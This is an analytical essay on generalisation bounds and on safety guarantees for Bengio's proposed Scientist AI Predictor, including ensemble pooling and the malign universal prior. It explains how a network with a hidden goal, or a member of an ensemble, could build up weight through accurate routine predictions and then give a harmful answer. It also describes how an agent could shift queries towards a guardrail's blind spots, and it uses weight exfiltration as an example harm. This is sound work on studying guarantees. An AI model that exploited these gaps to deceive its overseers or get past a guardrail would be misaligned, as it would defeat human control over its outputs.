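The bound limits the average loss of networks drawn from Q, as if the operator drew a new network for every query. The operator can instead average the networks' outputs over Q to get a single predictor. If the loss is convex, this predictor's loss is no higher than the networks' average loss, so the same bound applies to it. Squared error is convex and stays between 0 and 1. Log loss is also convex but has no upper limit, because an output of 0 gives infinite loss if the answer is yes.

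The usual remedy is to replace each output q with (1 − α)q + α/2. With α = 0.001, outputs stay between 0.0005 and 0.9995, and the losses span 7.6 nats. The gap becomes 7.6 times larger, growing from 0.05 to 0.38 nats, which is a lot given that always answering 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.69 nats.

For yes-or-no decisions, where the loss is not convex, the operator can take a majority vote of the networks, weighted by Q. Whenever the vote is wrong, the networks that are wrong together have at least half the probability under Q, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate under Q. If the bound limits that average to 8%, the vote is wrong on at most 16% of examples.

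Another option is to draw one network from Q and keep it. *Disintegrated* bounds cover this case. In the version that Alquier gives, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a number λ chosen in advance,

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + λ/(8n) + [ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(1/δ)]/λ

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the examples and the draw. The density ratio at the chosen network replaces the divergence. If its logarithm is 5,000 and λ is 200,000, a million examples again give a gap of 0.05. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) derives related bounds that use the Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions.

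Q still has to be spread out, so the engineer must add noise of a known size to the trained weights before freezing them. Ordinary training does, in a sense, draw a network at random, because the seed is random, but nobody can calculate the density of the resulting distribution over networks.

Another approach uses a discrete prior. A computer stores weights with finite precision, so there are finitely many networks of a given design, and a prior can give each one a positive probability. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that a posterior concentrated on a single network w then has a finite divergence from the prior, ln(1/P(w)). The most useful priors favour networks that compress well. If a network fits in a file of C bits, such a prior gives it a probability of about 2⁻ᶜ, and the penalty is about 0.69C nats. The 5,000 nats in the example correspond to a file of about 900 bytes.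 A network with 100 million weights at four bits each would need about 55 billion examples for the same gap of 0.05.

The simplest guarantee needs no prior over weights. The engineer freezes the trained network and tests it on n new examples. The network can't have adapted to these, so the gap is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.0012 for a million examples. This is about 40 times smaller than the PAC-Bayes gap.

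In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) object that holding back test data is a drawback when labelled examples are scarce, and that testing on such data doesn't explain why a model generalizes. The first objection hardly applies to an inference network that learns from simulated examples, because the simulator can produce more of them. For such a network, average loss gives little reason to prefer a distribution over weights to a single set of weights.

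### Bounds for large language models

For years PAC-Bayes bounds were vacuous for neural networks of practical size. Alquier illustrates this with a small network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1. Even if the network classifies all 10,000 training images correctly, the bound on its error rate is far above 1. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained bounds below 1 for practical networks. Alquier writes that these bounds were not tight but made the theory much more popular, and that later researchers tightened them, partly by using some of the data to choose a better prior.

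In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used compression to prove bounds for language models. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which only a short list of numbers could vary. A random seed determined everything else, so a small file could describe the model. For the version with 124 million parameters, they proved an average log loss of at most 12.12 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

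Compression made the model much worse. Its loss on new text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of that size, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous, so only the compressed model had a meaningful guarantee.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) extended the bounds to models in practical use. The earlier work had counted each document as one example because the tokens within a document depend on each other. The new proof allows for that dependence, so each token counts as an example. The team stored publicly available models with fewer bits per weight and computed the bounds without retraining the models. The GPT-2 and LLaMA2 rows below use different text datasets.

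| Model | Parameters | Bound on log loss (bits) | Random guessing (bits) | Bound on wrong top guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The larger models predict text better but have worse bounds. If every weight is stored separately, the file grows in proportion to the number of weights. The penalty grows with the square root of the file size, so a model with ten times as many weights has a penalty about 3.2 times as large.

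*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to repeat a model's training instead of listing its weights. At each step, a student model generates candidate training data and a stronger teacher model picks which to use. The resulting file records only the picks, which take few bits when the two models already agree. Anyone with the file and the starting weights can rebuild the student.

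Models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computation, needed about one bit per weight. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which held the previous record for such models, used four bits per weight, according to Qiu and colleagues. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula gives a penalty of at least 0.64 nats per token at one bit per weight and at least 2.0 nats at four bits. The new bounds also become tighter as models grow, but they apply only to the student, not the teacher.

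The same experiments provide a guarantee for ensembles, which a continuous prior cannot provide. Qiu's team trained ensembles of up to eight students on a shared stream of data from one teacher. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even though they had more weights in total. This advantage of averaging applies to average loss, and the students would all learn the same teacher's mistakes.

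Fine-tuned models can have much tighter bounds. The base model is fixed before anyone sees the fine-tuning data, so its size adds nothing to the penalty. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied models that learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a large adapter, then transferred its skill to a tiny one, which was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84–97% of the performance. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

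Lamb and colleagues applied the method to models that judge whether a chatbot's responses are safe, a job close to that of the Scientist AI's guardrail. One of their adapters for an 8-billion-parameter judge is only 80 bits. By their formula, its divergence is at most 63 nats, so with 10,000 labelled responses the bound above gives a gap of about 0.06. Errors in the base model count towards the judge's loss, so the guarantee covers them too.

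### When the Bayesian posterior is the wrong distribution

These bounds allow any Q. For log loss, one version of the bound is lowest when Q is the Bayesian posterior over weights, a result that *PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020) credits to Germain and colleagues. This does not by itself justify Bayesian averaging, because the bound concerns the mean of the networks' losses, while an operator who averages their outputs cares about the loss of the averaged output.

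Andrés Masegosa examined the difference in *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019). A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its weights gives the right probabilities. The posterior of a misspecified model can concentrate on the best single network as data accumulate, even though a mixture of networks would predict better.

Suppose the target for some type of query is 0.6, but only two weight settings are possible, and they output 0.2 and 0.9.

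| Predictor | Output | Expected log loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First network | 0.2 | 1.055 |
| Second network | 0.9 | 0.984 |
| Equal average | 0.55 | 0.678 |
| Best average (weights 3/7 and 4/7) | 0.6 | 0.673 |

Each example favours the second network by about 0.07 nats on average. After 1,000 examples, the posterior odds in its favour are typically about 5 × 10³⁰ to 1, so the Bayesian average outputs 0.9 and has a loss of 0.984. A plain ensemble of the two networks has a much lower loss of 0.678 because its weights don't depend on the evidence about which network is better.

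An inference network is misspecified whenever it is too small to compute the target posterior exactly, so this problem could occur in a Scientist AI. Masegosa proposes choosing Q with a tighter bound that also rewards disagreement between the networks, but Abe's team found that similar rewards often harmed ensembles of large classifiers. In the example, a larger network that can output 0.6 would also solve the problem.

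### Testing the bound on a rare failure

Suppose every network drawn from Q answers correctly except on one query in a million, where its loss is 1, the maximum. These failures add 0.000001 to the average true loss. The gap in the first example was 0.05, which is 50,000 times larger, so we can't use the bound to distinguish these networks from ones that never fail.

The gap shrinks slowly as examples are added, in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. With the divergence still at 5,000 nats, a gap of 0.000001 would require about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ examples. Testing one frozen network would require about 1.5 × 10¹² new examples for the same gap.

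The sharper form of the bound needs only about five billion examples, or three million for the frozen network, but it requires the measured loss to be exactly zero. That is impossible under log loss or squared error if the simulated answers are random. For example, when the target is 0.5, even a perfect network has a squared error of 0.25. Some of the training objectives that Bengio and colleagues propose do reach zero at the target, so the sharper form could apply to them.

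Even a very small gap would hold only if each kind of query arrived as often as it did in training. An output of 0.001 where the target is 0.5 adds almost nothing to the average loss if it happens on one query in a million. If such queries become one in a hundred after deployment, the same error adds 0.028 nats, which the bound does not cover. An AI agent could cause such a shift by repeatedly proposing the kind of action that its guardrail misjudges.

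Lamb and colleagues therefore require labelled examples from the same distribution as the deployed system's conversations, and a new calculation if that distribution changes. The token-level bounds of Lotfi and colleagues are even narrower, because they cover only passages from the training text, each followed by a newly sampled token.

An operator who can name the dangerous types of query can get a separate guarantee for each. With 10,000 new simulated examples of one type, the gap for a frozen network on that type is 0.012, however rare the type is in ordinary use. Covering a million types at once takes 10 billion examples but raises the gap only to 0.029, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of types. But a hidden goal might affect only a few queries within each type, or a type that nobody listed. A safety argument for the Predictor therefore requires a bound on something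 other than average loss, such as the chance that training produces a dangerous network.

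## A bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous network. They treat the trained Predictor as a random draw because chance details of training determine which network a run produces. The theorem applies at every step of training, including steps far from the optimum, where the 2025 argument about a unique best answer gives no guarantee.

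### What counts as dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event H, for example that the system has copied its weights to an outside server. For each answer, the network itself estimates the probability p of H if the system releases the answer and if the system withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by α or more compared with withholding it.

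The definition of danger uses the target posterior's probabilities instead of the network's. Let p₁ be the target posterior's probability of H if the system releases every answer that the guardrail lets through, and p₀ its probability of H if the system never answers. The network is dangerous if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > A_safe,

where the designers choose the limit A_safe. With p₀ = 0.001 and A_safe = 0.7, the odds of harm may roughly double. A network with p₁ = 0.0015 is then acceptable, and one with p₁ = 0.01 is dangerous. The definition does not mention goals, so it covers any network whose answers raise the risk too far.

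If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add, the probability of harm rises from 0.001 to about 0.96. Even the exact target posterior could therefore be dangerous by this definition. Bengio and colleagues assume that it is not, and say that designers must check this for each harm and each way of deploying the system. Under that assumption, a network that comes close enough to the target is also safe. The theorem is about the networks that training passes through before it gets that close.

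### The theorem and its proof

The proof sorts networks into *loss bands*, which are narrow ranges of the training objective, all equally wide. The *initialization distribution* is the distribution over networks before any training, when the weights are random. A few random networks would, by extraordinary luck, already have a low loss, so even the low-loss bands contain some. The bound has two factors:

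- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band under the initialization distribution.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band, at any step.

Let r_B be the dangerous share in band B before training, and let w_B be the probability that a training run is in band B at a given step. Then

P(dangerous) ≤ Σ w_B C_bad r_B ≤ C_bad R_shell,

because no r_B exceeds R_shell and the w_B add up to one. As with the change of measure in PAC-Bayes proofs, the argument starts from a distribution fixed in advance and adds a penalty for moving to the trained networks. Here the penalty covers only moves towards dangerous networks within a band. Training can move networks from high-loss to low-loss bands as strongly as it likes without loosening the bound.

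Suppose one network in a trillion is dangerous in the worst band, so R_shell = 10⁻¹².

| C_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous network |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁹ | 0.001 |
| 10¹² | 1 (no information) |

The bound holds for each training step separately. An engineer who saves 100 versions of the network during training and keeps the best one should multiply the bound by 100, because each version is another chance of a dangerous network. This raises the second bound to 10⁻⁷.

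### Why coordinated errors should be rare

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains the first factor with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough against a strong opponent, a player who moves at random for 100 turns has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of choosing well every time. Bengio argues that predictors that bias their answers to achieve a difficult goal are similarly rare among all predictors.

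The 2026 paper considers a Predictor that vets the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require 100 harmful replies to each, so the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. By the same calculation, an R_shell of 10⁻¹² corresponds to a harm that requires six errors.

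Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. If the errors are not independent, the figure could be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude, because a single rule inside the network could produce all 10,000 of them. For example, the network might underestimate harm whenever a reply makes the user more dependent on the chatbot. If one network in a million in some band has that rule, R_shell is at least 10⁻⁶, however many errors the harm requires.

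A network can also let harmful replies through without any such rule. If it outputs 0.5 for every query, its two estimates of harm are equal, so a guardrail that uses only their difference blocks nothing. This may be harmless when the system only publishes the network's own answers, but if the network vets a harmful chatbot with the same guardrail, every reply gets through. Networks may well give nearly constant outputs at the start of training, so R_shell could be close to 1 when they are used to vet a chatbot. Starting with outputs near 0.5 makes very low estimates of harm unlikely, as the paper points out, but this helps only if the guardrail uses the estimate itself and not a difference.

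A refined version of the theorem reduces this problem by bounding each band separately and weighting each bound by the probability that training is in that band. High-loss bands then contribute little to the overall bound for a finished network.

### A geometric version of the argument

The refined version also replaces the count of errors with geometry. Give each query its own dimension, so that a network's errors form an arrow from the target posterior to the network's answers. In the simplest case, networks in one band have arrows of equal length that point in random directions. If m of the d dimensions matter for the harm, an average arrow has a fraction m/d of its squared length in those dimensions. If harm requires a larger fraction v, the dangerous share is at most

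exp(−(d/2) D(v, m/d)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions.

Three further factors increase the bound to account for several error patterns that would cause the same harm, an initialization distribution that favours dangerous networks, and training that favours them. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithms of the first and third factors to grow in proportion to m. As an illustration, suppose d is a million, m is 10,000, and each of these two logarithms equals m, leaving out the second factor.

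| Fraction v that harm requires | Exponent from geometry (nats) | Exponent minus 20,000 | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1,957 | −18,043 | No information |
| 5% | 20,646 | 646 | 10⁻²⁸⁰ |
| 50% | 807,232 | 787,232 | 10⁻³⁴²⁰⁰⁰ |

The result goes from useless to astronomically small depending on v, which nobody has measured for a real harm.

The arrows are also unlikely to point in random directions. Rare queries hardly affect the loss, so errors can be much larger in their directions. The paper acknowledges that the geometric exponent can collapse if the harmful errors lie in such directions, and to prevent this it requires training to give queries about harm a minimum total weight. But if such queries make up 10% of training and there are 10¹² equally frequent ones, the 10,000 queries in the chatbot example would make up only one in a billion training queries. Outputting 0.001 on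 all of them, where the target is 0.5, would add about 0.000000003 nats to the average log loss.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper appeared, Bengio gave a simpler reason for confidence. He said that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do without incredible luck, and that not much evil can come from such a network. Typical random networks are indeed harmless, because they can do almost nothing. But the theorem compares a trained network with random networks in the same loss band. For a good predictor, those are the rare random networks that predict equally well, and it is much less obvious that they are harmless.

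### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Rarity alone is not enough. Winning strategies in Go are extremely rare among random ones, yet AlphaGo found one because its training rewarded winning. The case for a small C_bad is that a Scientist AI's training would never reward a network for what its answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*, and it restricts engineers in several ways:

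- The training objective cannot reward or penalize the effects of answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely desired.
- Engineers can choose between saved versions of the network only by measures computed from the fixed training data.
- If people later observe the effects of the system's answers, those observations can enter only a new data set for a new training run.

The network still has to predict what its answers would cause, because the guardrail depends on these predictions. Training therefore includes questions of the form "what would happen if the system published 0.3?", and the result cannot change what the network chooses to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these counterfactual questions is an open problem.

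The formal definition uses symmetry. For example, a counter might move one step left or right at random, with a move to the right becoming more likely when a higher probability of it is published. Left and right are equally likely beforehand, so consequence-invariant training must treat a network and its mirror image the same way. It can't favour a network that steers the counter towards +5 over one that steers it towards −5. A network that itself had this symmetry could not steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, but it could still hold the counter at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

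Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry to hold for the training process, but not for the trained network, whose ordinary errors will almost certainly break it. They accept that this requirement is strong and hard to verify from a system's behaviour, but they think engineers can build it into the training objective.

### Limited enrichment is an assumption

Even perfectly consequence-invariant training could have a large C_bad, because dangerous networks might share some other property that training favours. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, and the bound is useful only if C_bad is also much smaller than 1/R_shell. Bengio and colleagues do not prove that it is, but they argue that, without a reward for effects, training could concentrate on dangerous networks only if they happened to correlate with something training does use, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss.

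The online post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that predicts best is likely to be a *consequentialist*, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. If so, training for accuracy would also favour the kind of network that could pursue a hidden goal.

The 2026 paper replies that the internal cause of the errors does not matter. It argues that a planner hidden in the weights would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare in every band. This reply again depends on R_shell. A consequentialist could produce the whole pattern from one goal, so the number of errors reveals little about how rare such networks are. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen (also an author of the 2026 paper) and Hutter,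 disputes several accounts of how part of a trained network could become dangerous. Its argument concerns systems that learn to imitate, so it supports the Scientist AI only indirectly.

Evidence that C_bad is small does not show that R_shell is small. Mingard and colleagues found in experiments that training reaches particular solutions about as often as random sampling does, which suggests that C_bad is near 1 for the networks they studied. But random sampling favours simple solutions, and Hubinger worried that a network with a hidden goal may be simpler than an honest one. If so, R_shell would be large, and the bound would be useless even if C_bad were 1.

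Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice, but they propose ways to refute the claim that both are small. Researchers could train many networks, search for dangerous ones with similar losses, and test whether gradients or curvature predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks would count against the argument, but finding none would not prove it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio mentioned adding noise to training as one of the properties that make the guarantee possible. The paper is more cautiously worded: the effect of noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

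### Harms outside the bound

The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes that result from too little data or computation. This leaves out a lot in the chemical plant example, where a single output of 0.02 instead of the target 0.5 could lead the operator to heat the tank. If 1% of the networks in some band make that error, R_shell is at least 0.01, and the theorem cannot give a bound below 1% unless training makes the error rarer. Similarly, the network that never learned what laboratory tests imply can mislead the operator without having a goal or needing coordination.

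The target posterior can also be wrong about the world. Suppose theory A is true but the posterior gives it almost no weight. A network that matches this posterior will predict that the tank is safe, and it does not qualify as dangerous under the definition. More training would only bring the network closer to the posterior's mistaken prediction.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and excludes deliberate misuse and larger agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also exclude rigged training data and queries designed to mislead the network. An earlier critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. The theorem does not rule out such failures in systems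 that use the Predictor to choose actions.

### What the owner of one network learns

Suppose an operator accepts an R_shell of 10⁻¹² and a C_bad of 1,000, and then trains one network. Before the run, the chance that it will produce a dangerous network is at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. This bound does not depend on any inspection of the trained network, so it stays the same whether the network passes every safety test or fails one.

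The number also depends on the assumptions being true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they fail for this training recipe, and that if they fail, half of all runs produce a dangerous network. The overall chance of a dangerous network is then about 0.005, which is five million times the bound, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the assumptions fail.

This difference should change how the operator reacts to a warning. Suppose a test catches every dangerous network but also raises a false alarm for 1% of safe ones. If the operator's prior probability of danger is 10⁻⁹, an alarm raises it to only 10⁻⁷, and ignoring the alarm seems reasonable. If the prior is 0.005, the same alarm raises it to about 33%.

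### What more draws would add

An operator could train K networks with the same recipe. If the assumptions hold and the runs are independent, the chance that all K are dangerous is at most (10⁻⁹)ᴷ. But if the assumptions fail, they fail for every run, as in the common-cause model of hidden goals. The table gives the chance that all K networks are dangerous. Its last two columns include a 1% chance that the assumptions fail.

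| Networks | Assumptions certain to hold | If they fail, every run is dangerous | If they fail, half of all runs are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

More draws help most in the first column, where the risk is already negligible. They help in the last column only because the flawed recipe still produces some safe networks. Five draws also raise the chance there that at least one network is dangerous from 0.005 to about 0.0097, which matters if a single dangerous network can do harm within an ensemble.

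Extra runs could also test the recipe, but only roughly. Even with a perfect test for danger, five runs that all produced safe networks would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of runs are dangerous. Confirming a rate below 10⁻⁹ this way would take about three billion runs.

Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave systems of several interacting Predictors to future work. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to such systems, because networks that are each within the limit could exceed it together. With a limit of 0.7, two networks that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.6 both count as safe, but together they could raise it by 1.2. If an operator averages the networks' outputs, the result is a single predictor, which the theorem could in principle cover. But R_shell and C_bad would then have to describe averages of K networks, and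 they give no argument about how common dangerous averages are.

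## How far one deviant member can move a combined prediction

Whether an average of several networks is dangerous depends partly on how much one bad network can change it. A *deviant member* is a member of an ensemble whose answers depart from the target posterior in a coordinated way on some queries, for example because it has a hidden goal. Its influence depends on the formula that combines the outputs and on how the operator sets the members' weights. (If several members deviate together because their shared training gave them the same goal, their weights add up.)

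### Linear and logarithmic pools

The plain average is the simplest *linear pool*, which is a weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities. Suppose a deviant member has weight w and outputs d, and the weighted average of the other members is r. The pool's output is then

(1 − w)r + wd,

which differs from r by w(d − r). Since d and r both lie between 0 and 1, the deviant member can't move the result by more than w. If it outputs 0 for a real danger, it only multiplies the others' estimate by 1 − w. In an ensemble of ten equal members, it can bring a risk under the chemical plant's 5% limit only if the others' average is already below about 5.6%.

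Raising the estimate is easier than lowering it. If one of the ten members outputs 1, the pool's output is at least 0.1, so a single member can block every action. False alarms can also hide a danger from a guardrail that compares two estimates, such as the one in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Suppose nine members put the probability of harm at 0.01 if the system releases an answer and at 0.001 if it doesn't. By their estimates, release raises the log-odds of harm by 2.3. If the tenth member outputs 1 in both cases, the pool gives 0.109 and 0.1009, and the difference in log-odds shrinks to 0.09. An operator would need a separate limit on the estimate itself to catch this.

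The *logarithmic pool* averages the members' log-odds instead of their probabilities:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = Σ w_m ln(q_m/(1 − q_m)).

Log-odds have no lower or upper limit, so even a member with a small weight can have unlimited influence on the combined log-odds. In the table, nine members output 0.5, whose log-odds are 0, and the tenth outputs the value in the first column.

| Tenth member's output | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
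| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.451 | 0.39 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.45 | 0.01 |

Suppose the log-odds of ten members are averaged and nine of them output 0.5. If the tenth outputs 10⁻⁹, its log-odds are −20.7, so the average is −2.07, which corresponds to a probability of 0.11. If it outputs 10⁻¹³, the combined prediction is low enough that the operator heats the tank. Restricting all outputs to between 0.0005 and 0.9995 would limit the damage, since the deviant member could lower the combined prediction only to 0.32. However, the restriction would also prevent members from outputting a probability below 1 in 2,000 when the real risk is that low.

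Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) nevertheless defend the logarithmic pool in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* because confident forecasts have more influence on it. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One expert has strong evidence against the first, another has strong evidence against the second, and each divides almost all the probability equally between the other two outcomes. The linear pool gives the third outcome only about 50%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which is more sensible if both experts are right about their evidence.

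The logarithmic pool also gives the largest guaranteed improvement in log loss over picking a member at random. With outputs of 0.01 and 0.60, it gives 0.11, and its loss is 0.35 nats below the members' mean loss whether or not a runaway occurs. The linear pool gives 0.305, which is 1.37 nats better than the mean if a runaway occurs but only 0.10 nats better if none does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the same criterion leads to the linear pool when loss is squared error.

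This defence depends on extreme outputs being well founded. Neyman and Roughgarden show that a single expert can cause an arbitrarily large loss by assigning a tiny probability to the outcome that occurs, so they assume that every expert is calibrated. But calibration only makes such errors rare. A member that outputs 10⁻⁹ on a billion queries is perfectly calibrated if the answer to exactly one of them is yes, and that one could be the query about the tank.

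### Weights that follow past accuracy

Equal weights give a poor member as much influence as a good one. An operator can favor more accurate members by updating the weights with Bayes' rule, which raises or lowers each member's weight according to the probability it assigned to the observed outcome.

Suppose a member starts with a weight of 0.01, and its log loss is on average 0.01 nats per observation lower than that of the others, who all make the same predictions. This is a small advantage. The others would lose that much by outputting 0.57 when the right probability is 0.5. After n observations, the odds in the better member's favour are typically

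(0.01/0.99) × e^(0.01n).

The last column of the table shows the linear pool's output if this member then outputs 0 for a query and the others output 0.5.

| Observations | Member's weight | Pool's output if it deviates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.495 |
| 200 | 7% | 0.465 |
| 460 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 700 | 92% | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | just over 99.5% | 0.002 |

After 700 observations, this one member can pull the combined estimate below the plant's limit, even though the others output a 50% probability of a runaway.

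Bayes' rule would lower the member's weight for this error, but only afterwards. Suppose that after 1,000 observations the member outputs 0.01 instead of 0, and the tank explodes. Its weight falls from 99.5% to 82%. If it had output 10⁻⁹, its weight would have fallen almost to zero, but the plant would be destroyed in either case. In a Scientist AI, the weights might not fall at all, because its training rules keep the observed effects of its answers out of the system until a new training run.

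### Why a low total loss permits a costly error

Bayesian weights have a strong guarantee. Let p_m(x₁…xₙ) be the probability that member m gives to a whole sequence of observations, which is the product of its successive predictions. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w_m p_m(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w_m p_m(x₁…xₙ) for every member m,

where the w_m are the starting weights. The inequality holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking −ln of both sides gives

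total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of member m + ln(1/w_m).

The mixture makes the same successive predictions as a linear pool whose weights are updated by Bayes' rule. The *regret*, the amount by which the pool's total log loss exceeds that of member m, is therefore at most ln(1/w_m), where w_m is the member's starting weight. For a starting weight of 0.01, the limit is 4.6 nats for any number of observations.

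Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses this inequality to limit a mixture's errors when one member is exactly right. He measures each error by the squared Hellinger distance,

(√q − √p)² + (√(1 − q) − √(1 − p))²

for a yes-or-no question with true probability p, and shows that the expected total is at most ln(1/w). An output of 0.02 where the true probability is 0.5 has a distance of 0.4. If the right member starts with a weight of 0.01, the mixture can make at most 4.6/0.4, or about 11.5, errors of this size on average, however long it runs. But the operator of a chemical plant can't afford even one, and the bound doesn't limit when they occur. Hutter himself writes that total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

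After good predictions, the pool can make a very bad one without violating the regret bound. In the example with 1,000 observations, the pool's total loss is 5.4 nats below that of the other members. Those members started with a combined weight of 0.99, so the bound allows the pool's total loss to rise to 0.01 nats above theirs. The pool can therefore lose about 5.4 nats more than they do on the next prediction, which happens if it gives the actual outcome a probability of about 0.002 and they give it 0.5. The bound counts losses on all queries equally, so a member can build up its advantage on routine questions and lose it all on a dangerous one.

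### How a long context changes the weights

Weights can shift in the same way within a single query, even if nobody updates them between queries. Suppose the query comes with a long context c, such as the plant's full records, and the operator treats the ensemble as a mixture over whole sequences. The probability of an answer y is then

P(y | c) = Σ w_m p_m(c) p_m(y | c) / Σ w_m p_m(c).

Each member's weight is now proportional to w_m p_m(c), its original weight times the probability it gave the context. If a deviant member predicts a 1,000-word context better than the others by 0.01 nats per word, its weight again rises from 1% to just over 99.5% before it predicts the answer. Someone who can write part of the context could exploit this by choosing text that one member predicts unusually well.

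Averaging the answers with fixed weights, Σ w_m p_m(y | c), keeps the deviant member's weight at 1%, but the resulting averages can be inconsistent. In the earlier example of two networks, the averaged probability of Y given X was 0.305, but the other averages implied 0.482. Reweighting the networks once X is given removes this inconsistency, because their weights become 0.2 and 0.8 and their average becomes 0.482. A linear pool therefore can't both obey the rules of conditional probability and keep every member's influence fixed.

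An engineer can choose between the two without noticing, for example when training a single network on text that the ensemble generates. If the engineer draws one member at random to generate each whole text, the network learns to predict as the reweighted mixture does. If the engineer draws a new member for every word, the network learns the average with fixed weights.

### Malign hypotheses in universal priors

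The target posterior is itself a mixture, with theories in place of networks, so a theory could also gain weight through good predictions and then give a harmful answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in a 2016 blog post that *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses. His argument concerns the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, which includes every computer program that outputs predictions and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It takes no account of how long a program runs. Mark Xu set out the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020):

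1. A short program can simulate a whole universe. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough for one in which agents with goals evolve.
2. Those agents could work out that their universe's output contributes to predictions that someone elsewhere uses.
3. They could make that output match the person's observations, which would preserve their program's weight.
4. When an important decision depends on the prediction, they could change the output to get the result they want.

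One objection is that a program that predicts well and then switches must be longer than one that only predicts well. If the switch took 20 bits, it would reduce the program's weight by a factor of about a million. Xu replies that the switch needs no extra code, because the short program already simulates a universe whose agents decide to deviate through their own reasoning.

Other objections are that agents with different goals might cancel each other out, that simulating other universes would take too much computation, and that the agents couldn't tell which part of their universe the program outputs. Xu accepts that the amount of computation could deter them. A commenter on the post about Christiano's argument adds that a malign hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, and that such efficiency gaps are common.

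Cole Wyeth had doubted the argument for a different reason. He thought that if the universal prior gives significant weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should too, and its prediction is not an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he reports that he has partly changed his mind. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior isn't essential and that a more general argument can replace the part that uses it.

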